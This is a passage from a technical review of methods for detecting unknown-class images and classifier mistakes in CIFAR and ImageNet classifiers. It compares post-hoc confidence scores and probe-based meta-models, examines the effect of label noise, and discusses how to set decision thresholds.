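*Catalyst* uses the grid of activations that the network averages to produce each feature, because the average doesn't show whether a feature was moderately active everywhere or very active in one spot. The method calculates the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each grid, limits extreme values, adds the results and multiplies an existing score by the total. Hassan and colleagues often apply it to ReAct, an energy score calculated after capping unusually large features.

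*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) adds a nearest-neighbour score to a Mahalanobis score. The nearest-neighbour score uses the last layer's normalized features. The Mahalanobis score uses the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer and measures distance from one overall mean rather than ten class means. The Mahalanobis score also restores some of the magnitude information that normalization removes. *COMBOOD* combines the two scores with a fixed formula, unlike the meta-models of Chen and colleagues, which learn how to combine their inputs.

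Yahiaoui and colleagues divide the training images of each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of every monitored quantity within each cluster. These limits form a box around the cluster. They compare a new image with the best-fitting cluster of its predicted class, and the score gets worse as more values fall outside that cluster's box, or as they fall further outside it. One version averages this score over all ten classes, weighted by their softmax probabilities.

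| Unknown images | Source | Existing score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | Rajasekaran and colleagues | 89.73 (nearest neighbour) | 90.08 |
| CIFAR-100 only | Hassan and colleagues | 90.42 (ReAct) | 90.52 |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | Rajasekaran and colleagues | 90.64 (nearest neighbour) | 91.13 |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | Yahiaoui and colleagues | 90.64 (nearest neighbour) | 90.76 |
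| Four far sets | Rajasekaran and colleagues | 92.96 (nearest neighbour) | 94.64 |
| Four far sets | Yahiaoui and colleagues | 92.96 (nearest neighbour) | 95.15 |
| Six easier sets | Hassan and colleagues | 95.19 (ReAct) | 97.59 |

In these tests, post-hoc detection of near unknowns has barely improved since the 2023 baseline. On CIFAR-100 alone, the gains are 0.35 and 0.10 points. The largest gain on the two near sets together is 0.49 points, and that result is still below the 2023 results of LogitNorm and RotPred. On easier unknowns, the gains range from 1.7 to 2.4 points.

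Even the small gains on near unknowns should be interpreted with caution. Rajasekaran and colleagues report that most of their improvements over nearest neighbour are statistically significant. Their test compares two scores on the same images, so it accounts for chance in the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs. Across the three OpenOOD runs, the standard deviation of the nearest-neighbour AUC on near unknowns was 0.20, larger than the 0.12 gain that Yahiaoui and colleagues report.

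Results for individual datasets suggest why detection of near unknowns lags behind. Most of COMBOOD's improvement on far unknowns comes from house numbers, where the AUC rises from 92.67 to 99.06, while on handwritten digits it falls from 94.26 to 91.28. Values from early layers may reflect how smooth an image is, which distinguishes house numbers from CIFAR-10 images but doesn't distinguish CIFAR-100 photographs from them.

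Yahiaoui and colleagues tested whether adding earlier layers improved their method. With only the last hidden layer, the AUC was 92.52 on far unknowns and 90.04 on near ones. Adding the last three convolutional layers of each block raised the AUC to 95.24 on far unknowns but only to 90.75 on near ones. They attribute the smaller gain to small-scale patterns that near unknowns share with the training images.

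*Catalyst* made several scores worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images. Multiplying the MSP by the total based on the mean lowered its AUC from 88.17 to 71.94. The AUC of the energy score rose from 90.14 to 90.47 at best, while that of SCALE, another method that rescales features, fell from 88.60 to between 85.47 and 88.17. Hassan and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the last-layer features of known and unknown images. With their best combination, a threshold that accepted 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 49.6 percent of CIFAR-100 images.

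### What the number of classes changes

The MSP depends on the number of classes. If the top logit leads all the others by 6, the MSP is 0.978 with ten classes but only 0.288 with a thousand, because the 999 other terms in the softmax denominator add up. The maximum logit is the same in both cases. Similar classes lower the MSP further. If a photograph fits four dog breeds equally well, its MSP cannot exceed 0.25, even when the logits for all four breeds are high.

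In the OpenOOD results for a thousand ImageNet classes, the maximum logit beats the MSP by 4.34 points on far unknowns, compared with 0.37 on CIFAR-10. This larger lead helps to explain why the maximum logit gained popularity on ImageNet, although its lead there on near unknowns is only 0.44 points.

The rankings of other scores change more from test to test. The next table shows the MSP's AUC on near unknowns in four OpenOOD tests, then how many points each other score's AUC is above or below the MSP's. ASH is a post-hoc method that alters the features before calculating the energy score.

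| Known classes | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (CIFAR-10) | 88.03 | −0.45 | −3.83 | +2.61 | −12.76 |
| 100 (CIFAR-100) | 80.27 | +0.64 | −21.58 | −0.09 | −2.07 |
| 200 (part of ImageNet) | 83.34 | −0.84 | −21.41 | −1.77 | −0.96 |
| 1,000 (ImageNet) | 76.02 | −0.13 | −20.58 | −4.92 | +2.15 |

As the number of classes grows, nearest neighbour falls from the best score in the table to well below the MSP, while ASH improves relative to the MSP. On far unknowns, ASH scores 78.49 on CIFAR-10, 12.24 points below the MSP, and 95.74 with a thousand classes, 10.51 points above it. Someone who used an ImageNet ranking to choose a score for a ten-class classifier could easily choose one of the worst.

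ASH-S, the version of ASH that Hassan and colleagues describe, sets all but the most active features to zero, then multiplies the remaining ones by exp(s_1/s_2), where s_1 and s_2 are the sums of the features before and after the zeroing. If the remaining features held half the original total, the factor is exp(2), or 7.4. If they held 80 percent, it is exp(1.25), or 3.5. The rescaling therefore favours images whose activity is spread over many features. This helps only if activity is more widely spread for known images than for unknown ones, which depends on the network. Removing the weaker features can also discard evidence that the label is doubtful.

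ASH does not always do poorly with ten classes. In the *Catalyst* tests on CIFAR-10, it scored 87.60 on CIFAR-100 images, slightly below the MSP and 2.54 points below energy, but well above the 75.27 in OpenOOD. On the six easier sets it scored 95.95, well above the MSP. ASH has three versions and an adjustable cut-off, and the difference from the OpenOOD result may come from those choices or from how the network was trained. ASH can also fail with a thousand classes. On ImageNet, Yahiaoui and colleagues list near AUCs of 53.21 and 46.47 for ASH with two transformers, a different type of network. *CORE* attributes such failures to features that are not sparse, meaning that few are close to zero, so there is no clear set of weak ones to remove.

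Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for broader patterns across classifiers with 10 to 200 classes. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained transformer. They ranked the scores by AUGRC, a measure that averages over all thresholds how often the system accepts a wrong prediction, and used statistical tests to group scores that were too close to separate. They compared unknown images only with known images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

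With VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit were consistently among the best scores on near unknowns. Scores based on the arrangement of the features did better as the number of classes grew and the unknown images became less similar to the known ones. The paper attributes this to neural collapse, in which training tends to draw the features of each class towards a single point and space those points at equal angles. On CIFAR-10, the classes were well separated, so the correct class's logit was consistently much larger than the others, and energy and the maximum logit reliably measured that gap. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, the features also formed tight clusters around their class means, and the best scores compared the direction of an image's features with those means or with its neighbours. The transformer's features were less collapsed, and different scores performed best.

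These findings only partly match OpenOOD, where energy and the maximum logit were slightly behind the MSP on CIFAR-10's near unknowns. The study left out the classifier's mistakes, but that is unlikely to explain the difference, since the maximum logit's advantage over the MSP in the ImageNet-OOD experiments came from such mistakes. Differences in the network, training methods and measure are more plausible causes. The study did not test the plain nearest-neighbour score, which was the strongest of the main scores in OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 test.

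None of these comparisons changes only the number of classes. The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 comes closest, because OpenOOD uses the same type of network, image size and total number of training images for both. But CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000, and accuracy is 77.25 percent instead of 95.06. The near unknowns also differ, since each dataset serves as an unknown set for the other. Any of these differences could have contributed to the drop in ASH's deficit on near unknowns, from 12.76 points on CIFAR-10 to 2.07 on CIFAR-100.

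## Meta-models trained to predict the classifier's mistakes

The MSP, the energy score and the nearest-neighbour distance are fixed formulas. Chen and colleagues instead learn the score from examples. They run the base classifier on images outside its training set, record whether each predicted label is right, and train a meta-model to estimate the probability that a label is right. That probability serves as the confidence score.

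The comparison is between a blackbox meta-model, which receives only the ten final softmax outputs, and a whitebox meta-model, which also receives information from the network's earlier layers. Those layers may contain useful information that the final outputs have lost.

### From 50,000 images to a score

The method needs three separate sets of images, so the base classifier is trained on only 30,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A network usually labels its own training images almost perfectly, so they would give the meta-model few mistakes to learn from. The base classifier mislabels about 960 images in a set of 10,000 it wasn't trained on.

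The researchers first use those 10,000 images to train linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations of one layer as its input, while the base classifier stays fixed. For layer i with activations x_i, the probe computes

ten outputs of probe i = softmax(W_i x_i + b_i),

and training adjusts W_i and b_i to predict the image's class. Alain and Bengio proposed probes in 2016 as a way to interpret networks. Here the probes reduce each layer's activations to ten numbers that mean the same thing at every layer. For the most part, probes on deeper layers are more accurate.

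Each of the 17 probes has ten outputs, so each image yields 170 numbers. The researchers sort each probe's outputs by the final layer's ranking of the classes. If the final layer ranks "dog" first and "cat" second, the first number from every probe is its output for "dog" and the second is its output for "cat". A meta-model can then learn a general rule, such as that a label is more likely to be correct if the layer 12 probe already gives it a high output, without learning the rule separately for each class. But the sorted numbers no longer show which class came first, so the meta-model can't learn that some labels are wrong more often than others.

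The meta-model takes the 170 numbers, f_1 to f_170, and learns to predict 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. The simpler version is logistic regression:

s = θ_1 f_1 + … + θ_170 f_170

score = exp(s) / (1 + exp(s)).

Training chooses the weights θ, with a penalty on large ones. The other version, gradient boosting, adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. Trees can express conditions, so a high output for "dog" at the last layer might count for less when the output at layer 12 is low. The blackbox versions apply the same two techniques to only the ten final outputs.

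Chen and colleagues used the remaining 10,000 images to choose settings such as the depth of the trees. They also tried a small neural network as the meta-model, which did about as well as boosting, and more flexible probes, which didn't improve the final score.

Suppose a real dog and the invented raccoon produce the same ten final outputs, with 0.853 for "dog", but the probe at layer 12 gives "dog" 0.6 for the real dog and 0.2 for the raccoon. A whitebox meta-model can use the probe's outputs to rank the raccoon lower, but a blackbox one must give both images the same score because it uses only the final outputs.

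### Detection without unknown images

None of this training uses images from unknown classes. The meta-model learns to distinguish right labels from wrong ones on photographs of the ten known classes. It gives the raccoon a low score only if the raccoon's probe outputs resemble those of an ordinary mistake, such as a cat labelled "dog". It gives a high score to an unknown-class image whose probe outputs resemble those of a correctly labelled dog at every layer.

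The meta-model also has no separate measure of how unfamiliar an image is. If an image produces a combination of probe outputs that never occurred in training, logistic regression still adds up the weighted outputs, and the trees still sort the image into one of their branches. The score could be high or low.

On the other hand, the meta-model doesn't need to distinguish mistakes from unknown images, because Chen and colleagues count both as wrong predictions.

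### Clean labels and noisy labels

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment once with the original labels and once after picking 30 percent of the images at random and replacing each correct label with one of the other nine. They left the test labels unchanged. They describe changing labels only for the images used to train and tune the meta-model. However, they call the condition "noisy base" as well as "noisy meta", and the classifier's test accuracy fell from 90.4 to 77.4 percent, so the classifier's training labels must have been noisy too.

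The table gives the AUC for separating correct predictions from wrong ones, first on CIFAR-10 alone and then on the mixed pool with CIFAR-100.

| Score | Clean labels, CIFAR-10 | Clean labels, mixed pool | Noisy labels, CIFAR-10 | Noisy labels, mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Blackbox, logistic | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Blackbox, boosted | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
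| Probes, logistic | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Probes, boosted | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

With clean labels, the meta-models did not improve on the MSP. The boosted probes matched it to two decimals on both tests, and the logistic probes did worse. The logistic probes had enough information to roughly match the MSP, since the 170 numbers include the last layer's outputs, and a logistic model using only those would rank images much as the MSP does. The researchers tried a version that drops uninformative features but found no satisfactory explanation. One possible explanation is that the probes and the meta-model were trained on the same 10,000 images. The probes' outputs were probably more accurate on those images than on new ones, which could have led the logistic model to give them too much weight.

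With noisy labels, the boosted probes beat the MSP's AUC by 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.12 on the mixed pool. On the mixed pool, 0.05 of the gain came from learning from the final outputs alone, and the other 0.07 came from adding the earlier layers. The boosted probes were better at detecting unknown images as well as mistakes. When the AUC is split into mistakes and unknowns, the AUC against CIFAR-100 images alone is about 0.72 for the MSP and 0.83 for the boosted probes.

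The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than some of the paper's wording. The introduction correctly ties the probes' advantage on known classes to noisy training data, but the discussion describes probes as "significantly better in noisy settings and also in out-of-domain settings". For the mixed pool, this is true only in the noisy condition. A reader with a cleanly trained classifier could easily expect from this that probes would detect unknown classes better, but the table shows no such improvement.

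### Why noise hurts the MSP more than the probes

Random label noise does not have to damage the MSP's ranking. Suppose the correct probability of "dog" for some image is p. After the noise, an image of a dog keeps its label 70 percent of the time, and an image of anything else becomes "dog" with probability 0.3/9. A network that learned the noisy labels' probabilities exactly would therefore output

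0.7p + (0.3/9)(1 − p) = 0.033 + 0.667p.

This increases with p, so the predicted classes and the order of the images by MSP would stay the same. The drop in accuracy shows that the real network did not learn these probabilities exactly. Networks with many parameters tend to memorize individual wrong labels, especially late in training, which distorts their outputs in ways that no simple rescaling can undo.

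The same formula explains how a meta-model can learn from noisy labels. If the researchers judged right and wrong by the altered labels, as their set-up implies, about half of the predictions marked "wrong" in the meta-model's training set were actually right. But if q is the chance that a prediction is truly right, the chance that it is marked "right" is 0.033 + 0.667q. This increases with q, so ranking predictions by either chance gives the same order. The noise makes that order harder to learn from 10,000 examples, but does not change it.

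Chen and colleagues measured how heavily the boosted trees relied on each of the 170 numbers to see which probes mattered. With clean labels, the most important numbers were the outputs of layer 17, the last layer, for the two highest-ranked classes. A high first output and a large lead over the second are signs of a correct label, and the MSP already captures most of this information. With noisy labels, the trees made almost no use of layer 17. They relied mainly on the top two or three classes at layer 16, and to a lesser degree on layers 12 to 15.

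The researchers conjecture that the meta-model was "hedging" against the noise, because wrong labels directly affect the last layer while earlier layers keep more robust features. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, so trees can split on one rather than another for minor reasons. A direct test would remove layer 17, or layers 12 to 15, and check how far the AUC falls.

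Another, simpler possibility is that part of the gain comes from refitting the output layer on new data rather than from the depth of the features. The probe at layer 16 is in effect a new output layer, fitted to 10,000 images that the base classifier never trained on and whose wrong labels it therefore could not have memorized.

### Label noise in later studies

Later work supports the idea that inner layers help when training labels are wrong. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 post-hoc scores on 396 classifiers, using three architectures and 22 sets of training labels, some clean, some with real human errors and some with artificial noise. The unknown images were mostly far from the training classes, such as digits, textures, satellite pictures and food. With only 9 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUC for separating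 known from unknown images fell by more than 0.05.

The next table shows how five of the scores performed on CIFAR-10 when the wrong labels were spread evenly at random. Each value is the score's best result across all architectures and training runs.

| Score | No wrong labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.913 | 0.824 | 0.807 | 0.801 |
| Energy | 0.913 | 0.816 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
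| Nearest neighbour | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.851 | 0.841 |
| GRAM | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.905 | 0.880 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.804 | 0.841 |

GRAM and the multi-layer Mahalanobis score are the only two of the 20 that use layers at different depths. Across all the training sets, their AUC depended least on the classifier's accuracy. In the table, however, the multi-layer Mahalanobis score lost almost 0.09 at the lowest noise level. Both scores worked best with ResNet-18 and often did worse than chance with the other two architectures. Chen and colleagues tested only a residual network, so their gain may not carry over to other designs.

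For most scores, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that real human labeling errors did less harm than the same number of random ones. People tend to confuse particular classes and particular images, so a network can learn to assign lower confidence in those cases. Chen and colleagues give crowdsourced labels as an example of where their noisy condition would arise, but they used random errors, which probably exaggerates the benefit for such labels.

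In the 2024 study, the MSP's median AUC for separating mistakes from unknown images was about 0.5, however accurate the classifier was. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues treat this as a serious flaw because they want a detector to accept all known-class images, even those the classifier gets wrong. The result is encouraging for a meta-model that has to catch unknown images by their resemblance to mistakes, because it means the two groups look alike in the classifier's output.

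#### Training methods that resist noise

An engineer who expects wrong labels can also train the base classifier with a method that looks for labels that are probably wrong and ignores or replaces them. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such methods. On CIFAR-10 with 50 percent label noise, six of them reached accuracies between 93.7 and 97.3 percent, far above the 77.4 percent that Chen and colleagues' network reached with 30 percent noise.

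Detection recovered less reliably. On near unknowns from CIFAR-100, the energy score's AUC for those six classifiers ranged from 0.483 to 0.907. These are single runs, but the range is too wide for chance alone to explain. Mao and colleagues attribute it to what they call uncertainty collapse, in which mistakes made with low confidence get the same scores as unknown images. In one clean-versus-noisy comparison, the AUC for separating mistakes from unknown images fell from about 0.71 to 0.50, even though the classifier made fewer mistakes.

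This explanation can account for only part of the drop in AUC. The classifier with an AUC of 0.483 was 93.9 percent accurate, so mistakes made up only 6.1 percent of the known-class images and could lower the AUC by at most 0.061. The images it classified correctly must also have been barely distinguishable from unknown images, with an AUC of no more than 0.52.

*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025) gives a broader reason. Noise-resistant training mainly corrects the output probabilities, while distance-based detection depends on the features. The paper's method therefore also cleans the features during training. With ten classes, clean features should lie close to a space of about ten dimensions, so the method finds the ten strongest directions in each batch and penalizes the part of the features outside them. It then applies the nearest-neighbour score to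 the cleaned features. The paper reports large improvements over existing detectors, especially at high noise levels.

A probe-based meta-model is a way to look for better evidence inside the damaged network without changing it, so it may still be useful when retraining is impossible. The 2019 experiment can't show whether it would add anything to a network trained with one of the newer methods.

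### A rerun with clean labels

Chen and colleagues used one architecture and one set of unknown classes, and reported a single AUC for each condition, with no spread over repeated training runs. Shen, Bu and colleagues fill some of these gaps in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning Using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (2023), where they applied the whitebox method to VGG16, a convolutional network without residual units, trained on CIFAR-10 with clean labels. The table gives average AUCs over five trials, with standard deviations. For unknown images, the AUC measures how well the scores separate known from unknown images.

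| Task | MSP | Whitebox meta-model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on CIFAR-10 | 0.921 ± 0.002 | 0.902 ± 0.001 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.863 ± 0.044 | 0.969 ± 0.009 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.904 ± 0.012 | 0.952 ± 0.012 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.887 ± 0.005 | 0.893 ± 0.022 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.873 ± 0.011 | 0.889 ± 0.025 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.857 ± 0.081 | 0.964 ± 0.010 |

The whitebox method can help with clean labels, but mainly on images that clearly differ from the training set. On Tiny ImageNet, the closest match to the CIFAR-100 test, the gain is smaller than the spread between trials, which is consistent with the tie that Chen and colleagues found. Post-hoc scores that use early layers also improved mainly on unknown images far from the training set. The gain on corrupted images would count against the method in OpenOOD v1.5, which treats such images as known.

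The method was worse than the MSP at finding the classifier's mistakes, the task it is trained for. On CIFAR-100 with another network the gap was larger, with the MSP scoring 0.868 and the method 0.803. The difference of 0.12 between the MSP and the boosted probes in the 2019 results is several times the largest spread for the whitebox method in this table, but where the 2019 scores tie at two decimals, either could be slightly better.

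### Learning a correction to the MSP

Some other learned scores have also detected mistakes less well than the MSP. Qiu and Miikkulainen, in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2022), compared several on a VGG16 classifier for CIFAR-10, using average precision with mistakes as the positives. The MSP scored 0.471. Introspection-Net, a blackbox meta-model that predicts from the logits whether the classifier's label is right, scored 0.421. ConfidNet, which learns to predict the probability of the true class, scored 0.458.

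Their own method, RED, keeps the MSP and learns only a correction to it. Each training image has a target of 1 if the classifier's label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the meta-model learns to predict the target minus the MSP. If the MSP is 0.7, this difference is +0.3 for a right label and −0.7 for a wrong one. For a new image, RED adds the predicted difference to the MSP. It scored 0.499, a gain that was small but statistically significant across ten runs.

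RED predicts the correction with a Gaussian process, which compares each new case with similar training cases. When an image resembles none of them, the predicted correction shrinks towards zero and the score approaches the MSP. This prevents wild corrections, but it also means that the corrected score adds little to the MSP for an unfamiliar image.

The Gaussian process also outputs a variance, which is larger when there are few similar training cases. Qiu and Miikkulainen use this as a second score for unknown images. With house numbers as the unknowns, its average precision was 0.863, compared with 0.830 for the MSP. A system can therefore use one score to look for mistakes and another to look for unfamiliar images, which Chen and colleagues' meta-model does not allow. RED needs mistakes to learn from, so it cannot work if the classifier labels every available training and validation image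 correctly.

### The Dirichlet meta-model

Shen and colleagues also separate the two kinds of doubt, but their meta-model learns to predict the image's class rather than the classifier's mistakes. It attaches small layers at several depths of the fixed network and combines their outputs to produce a number g_k for each class k. It then computes α_k = exp(g_k), which is always positive. The ten α values define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of ten class probabilities. The expected probability of class k is α_k / α_0, where α_0 is the sum of the ten α values.

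Two images can have the same expected probabilities but different totals. Suppose one image has an α of 41 for "dog" and 1 for each other class, while another has 8.2 for "dog" and 0.2 for each other class. Both give "dog" an expected probability of 0.82, but the totals are 50 and 10. The larger total means the distribution is concentrated more tightly around those probabilities, which the researchers interpret as greater familiarity with the image.

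The logarithm of this total is

log α_0 = log(exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_10)),

so ranking images by α_0 is the same as ranking them by an energy score computed from the meta-model's outputs. What changes is the training. Ordinary cross-entropy ignores a constant added to all ten outputs, whereas the Dirichlet meta-model maximizes

ψ(α_y) − ψ(α_0) − λ × KL.

Here y is the correct class and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm for large values. KL measures how far the distribution is from one in which every α equals 1, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The first two terms favor outputs that give the correct class a large share of the total, and the penalty discourages large totals that don't increase that share. The overall level of the outputs therefore affects the training objective directly.

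On the VGG16 classifier, one measure based on this distribution reached an AUC of 1.000 (rounded) on house numbers and 0.981 on Tiny ImageNet. Both the extra layers and the Dirichlet training were necessary. On Tiny ImageNet, the AUC was at most 0.896 with only the final layer, and at most 0.903 with all the chosen layers but ordinary cross-entropy. For detecting the classifier's mistakes, the meta-model's largest expected probability had an AUC of 0.922, almost identical to the MSP's 0.921.

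The Tiny ImageNet result is far above the roughly 0.91 that the best post-hoc scores reach on OpenOOD's near unknowns, but it needs careful interpretation. Shen and colleagues decide when to stop training by adding noise to validation images and checking how well the meta-model separates them from the originals. This requires no real unknown images, but it favours a meta-model that responds to pixel noise. Such a meta-model would do especially well on the older resized version of Tiny ImageNet, which contains artificial noise. The tests also don't include CIFAR-100 as an unknown set for the CIFAR-10 classifier, so they don't show an improvement on the unknowns that Chen and colleagues used.

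### Comparing layers with a class prototype

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) keeps the layer-by-layer evidence but drops the meta-model. Its method, MACS, first compresses the input to each chosen layer into a short list of numbers. It then clusters the training images by these numbers and records how often each class occurs in each cluster. MACS uses a new image's position among the clusters to estimate the probability of each class at that layer, much as a linear probe would.

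Placing the estimates side by side gives a grid G, with one row per class and one column per layer. For each class, MACS also builds a prototype P by adding up the grids of training images that the classifier labelled correctly and confidently, then normalizing each column. The score is the similarity between the image's grid and the prototype of its predicted class:

score = (sum of P × G over all cells) / (‖P‖ × ‖G‖).

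A raccoon labelled "dog" scores low if its evidence builds up through the layers differently than it does for typical dogs. The prototypes use only correct predictions, so the score doesn't depend on having enough mistakes to learn from.

The researchers tested MACS on two CIFAR-100 classifiers, VGG16 (77.0 percent accuracy) and a vision transformer (86.6 percent). The last row of the table is for known-class images altered by an adversarial attack called BIM.

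| Task | MSP, VGG16 | MACS, VGG16 | MSP, transformer | MACS, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Places365 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| House numbers | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| BIM attack | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

MACS is worse than the MSP at finding ordinary mistakes and roughly equal to it on unknown images, apart from a gain on Places365 with the transformer. Both sets of unknown images are far from the training classes. MACS is clearly better on the attack, where the MSP performs close to chance because the attack drives up the output for the wrong class. Chen and colleagues found something similar with label noise, in that inner layers helped most when something had made the final outputs unreliable. MACS also takes extra time to compute, adding 2.8 times the classifier's own running time on VGG16.

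At a threshold that accepts 95 percent of correct predictions, MACS accepted 46 percent of the house numbers with VGG16 and the MSP accepted 57 percent, although the MSP had the slightly higher AUC. MACS accepted 63 percent of the classifier's mistakes, and the MSP accepted 65 percent.

Capelli and colleagues also tested a logistic regression that resembles a whitebox meta-model. It combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers and is trained on the classifier's right and wrong answers. Its AUC for detecting mistakes was only 0.61 with VGG16 and 0.56 with the transformer. Distance to the nearest class is weak evidence about whether the label is right. The regression also learned from mistakes on the classifier's own training images, which may not represent its mistakes on new ones. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by setting aside 10,000 images.

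### Moving a meta-model to another hospital

A meta-model learns from a classifier's mistakes on one collection of images, which may differ from its mistakes elsewhere. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this with two networks trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers fitted a logistic meta-model on NIH patients and applied it to other NIH patients and to patients at Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. The medical findings were the same everywhere, so the test concerns a change of setting rather than unknown classes.

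The meta-model was trained to spot false alarms, in which the network reports a finding that isn't there. Between 47 and 66 percent of the reported findings were false, depending on the site and network. The basic meta-model used the margin by which the network's output exceeded its threshold and how much the output changed when the X-ray was mirrored. A second version added a measure from a saliency map, a heat map of the image regions that influenced the decision. The measure is the share of the heat that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies.

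Adding the heat map barely helped at any site. The researchers could rule out a gain in AUC of more than 0.011 for either network. In Hanoi, the heat map lowered the meta-model's AUC by 0.023 with the convolutional network.

The reason was that the relation between concentrated heat and false alarms reversed between NIH and Hanoi. At NIH, after accounting for the other two inputs, heat concentrated on the chest was slightly more common for false alarms, so the meta-model gave it a weight of −0.071. In Hanoi, concentrated heat was a sign of a true finding, and a meta-model fitted there gave it a weight of +0.348. Chapagai and colleagues suspect that much of the reversal reflects a different mix of findings. Some findings produce more concentrated heat than others, and some are more often false alarms. If the mix changes, the overall relation can reverse even if little changes within each finding.

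The margin, the simplest confidence score in the study, was more dependable than the heat map. Keeping only the half of the findings with the largest margins lowered the convolutional network's false-alarm rate in Hanoi from 56.6 to 42.1 percent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat lowered it to 50.3 percent. Even when the researchers refitted the meta-model with labelled X-rays from Hanoi, the heat map did not clearly improve it.

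## Choosing a threshold and acting on it

A working system uses a single threshold. The threshold's usefulness depends on how many images from unknown classes the system receives and how serious each kind of error is. Chen and colleagues published enough detail about one threshold to estimate how many errors of each kind would occur.

### One threshold on the mixed pool

Chen and colleagues use the classifier trained with noisy labels as their example. It classifies 7,740 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They picked thresholds that accept 70 percent of the correct predictions, about 0.59 for the boosted meta-model and about 0.51 for the MSP. On CIFAR-10 images alone, precision was 0.95 for the meta-model and 0.87 for the MSP. Adding the 10,000 CIFAR-100 images lowered precision to about 0.71 and 0.54.

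Seventy percent of 7,740 is 5,418 correct predictions. If they make up 95 percent of the known-class images that the meta-model accepts, it accepts about 5,703 of those images, including 285 mistakes. If they make up 71 percent of everything it accepts from the pool, it accepts about 7,631 images in total, so about 1,928 of them must come from unknown classes.

| At 70 percent recall | Meta-model | MSP |
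|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted, of 7,740 | 5,418 | 5,418 |
| Mistakes accepted, of 2,260 | about 290 | about 810 |
| Unknown-class images accepted, of 10,000 | about 1,930 | about 3,810 |

These counts are calculated from rounded figures. Because of rounding in the precisions alone, the number of unknown-class images could be anywhere from 1,840 to 2,010 for the meta-model and from 3,680 to 3,940 for the MSP. The difference between the two counts is much larger than that uncertainty.

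Chen and colleagues describe the meta-model's smaller loss of precision as a form of robustness. The size of the loss depends on the pool, but the acceptance rates also support their conclusion. For the same number of correct predictions, the meta-model accepts about half as many unknown-class images. It still accepts a larger share of unknown-class images (19 percent) than of ordinary mistakes (13 percent), as expected for a model trained only on mistakes. The two scores had the same AUC with clean labels, so there is little reason to expect a similar gap in that case.

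### The same threshold with fewer unknown images

Suppose the pool contained 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images instead of 10,000. With the same classifier, scores and thresholds, the meta-model would still accept about 19 percent of these unknown-class images and the MSP about 38 percent, but that would be only about 193 and 381 images.

| Unknown-class images in the pool | Precision, meta-model | Precision, MSP |
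|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

A precision of 0.92 and one of 0.71 can therefore describe the same detector. The correct-versus-rest AUC changes much less. Reducing the number of unknown-class images from 10,000 to 1,000 raises it from 0.84 by roughly 0.02 for the meta-model and from 0.72 by 0.01 for the MSP. A reader can calculate the precision for any mix of the same kinds of image from the three acceptance rates, but not from the precision for one mix alone.

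The best threshold also depends on the mix of known-class and unknown-class images. Suppose a narrow band of scores contains 100 of every 10,000 known-class images, 80 labeled correctly and 20 incorrectly, and 100 of every 10,000 unknown-class images. If accepting a wrong label is three times as bad as sending an image to a person, accepting is better whenever fewer than a third of the labels in the band are wrong.

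| Unknown-class images per 10,000 known | Labels in the band that are wrong | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | accept |
| 1,000 | 27% | accept |
| 10,000 | 60% | send to a person |

The best threshold lies below this band in the first two cases and above it in the third. Recalibrating the score on known-class images would not fix this, because we can't tell from those images how many images from unknown classes will arrive.

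### Setting the threshold from known-class images

A designer who has no unknown-class images can still control how many known-class images the system rejects. To accept 95 percent of them, the designer scores a separate set of known-class images, which don't need labels, and puts the threshold just above the lowest 5 percent of scores. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) sets its threshold with 1,000 unlabelled images and points out that the usual benchmark figure is computed with a threshold set on the test images themselves. The two methods give similar results if the test images resemble the separate set. With 1,000 images, chance alone would usually put the true acceptance rate between about 93.6 and 96.4 percent.

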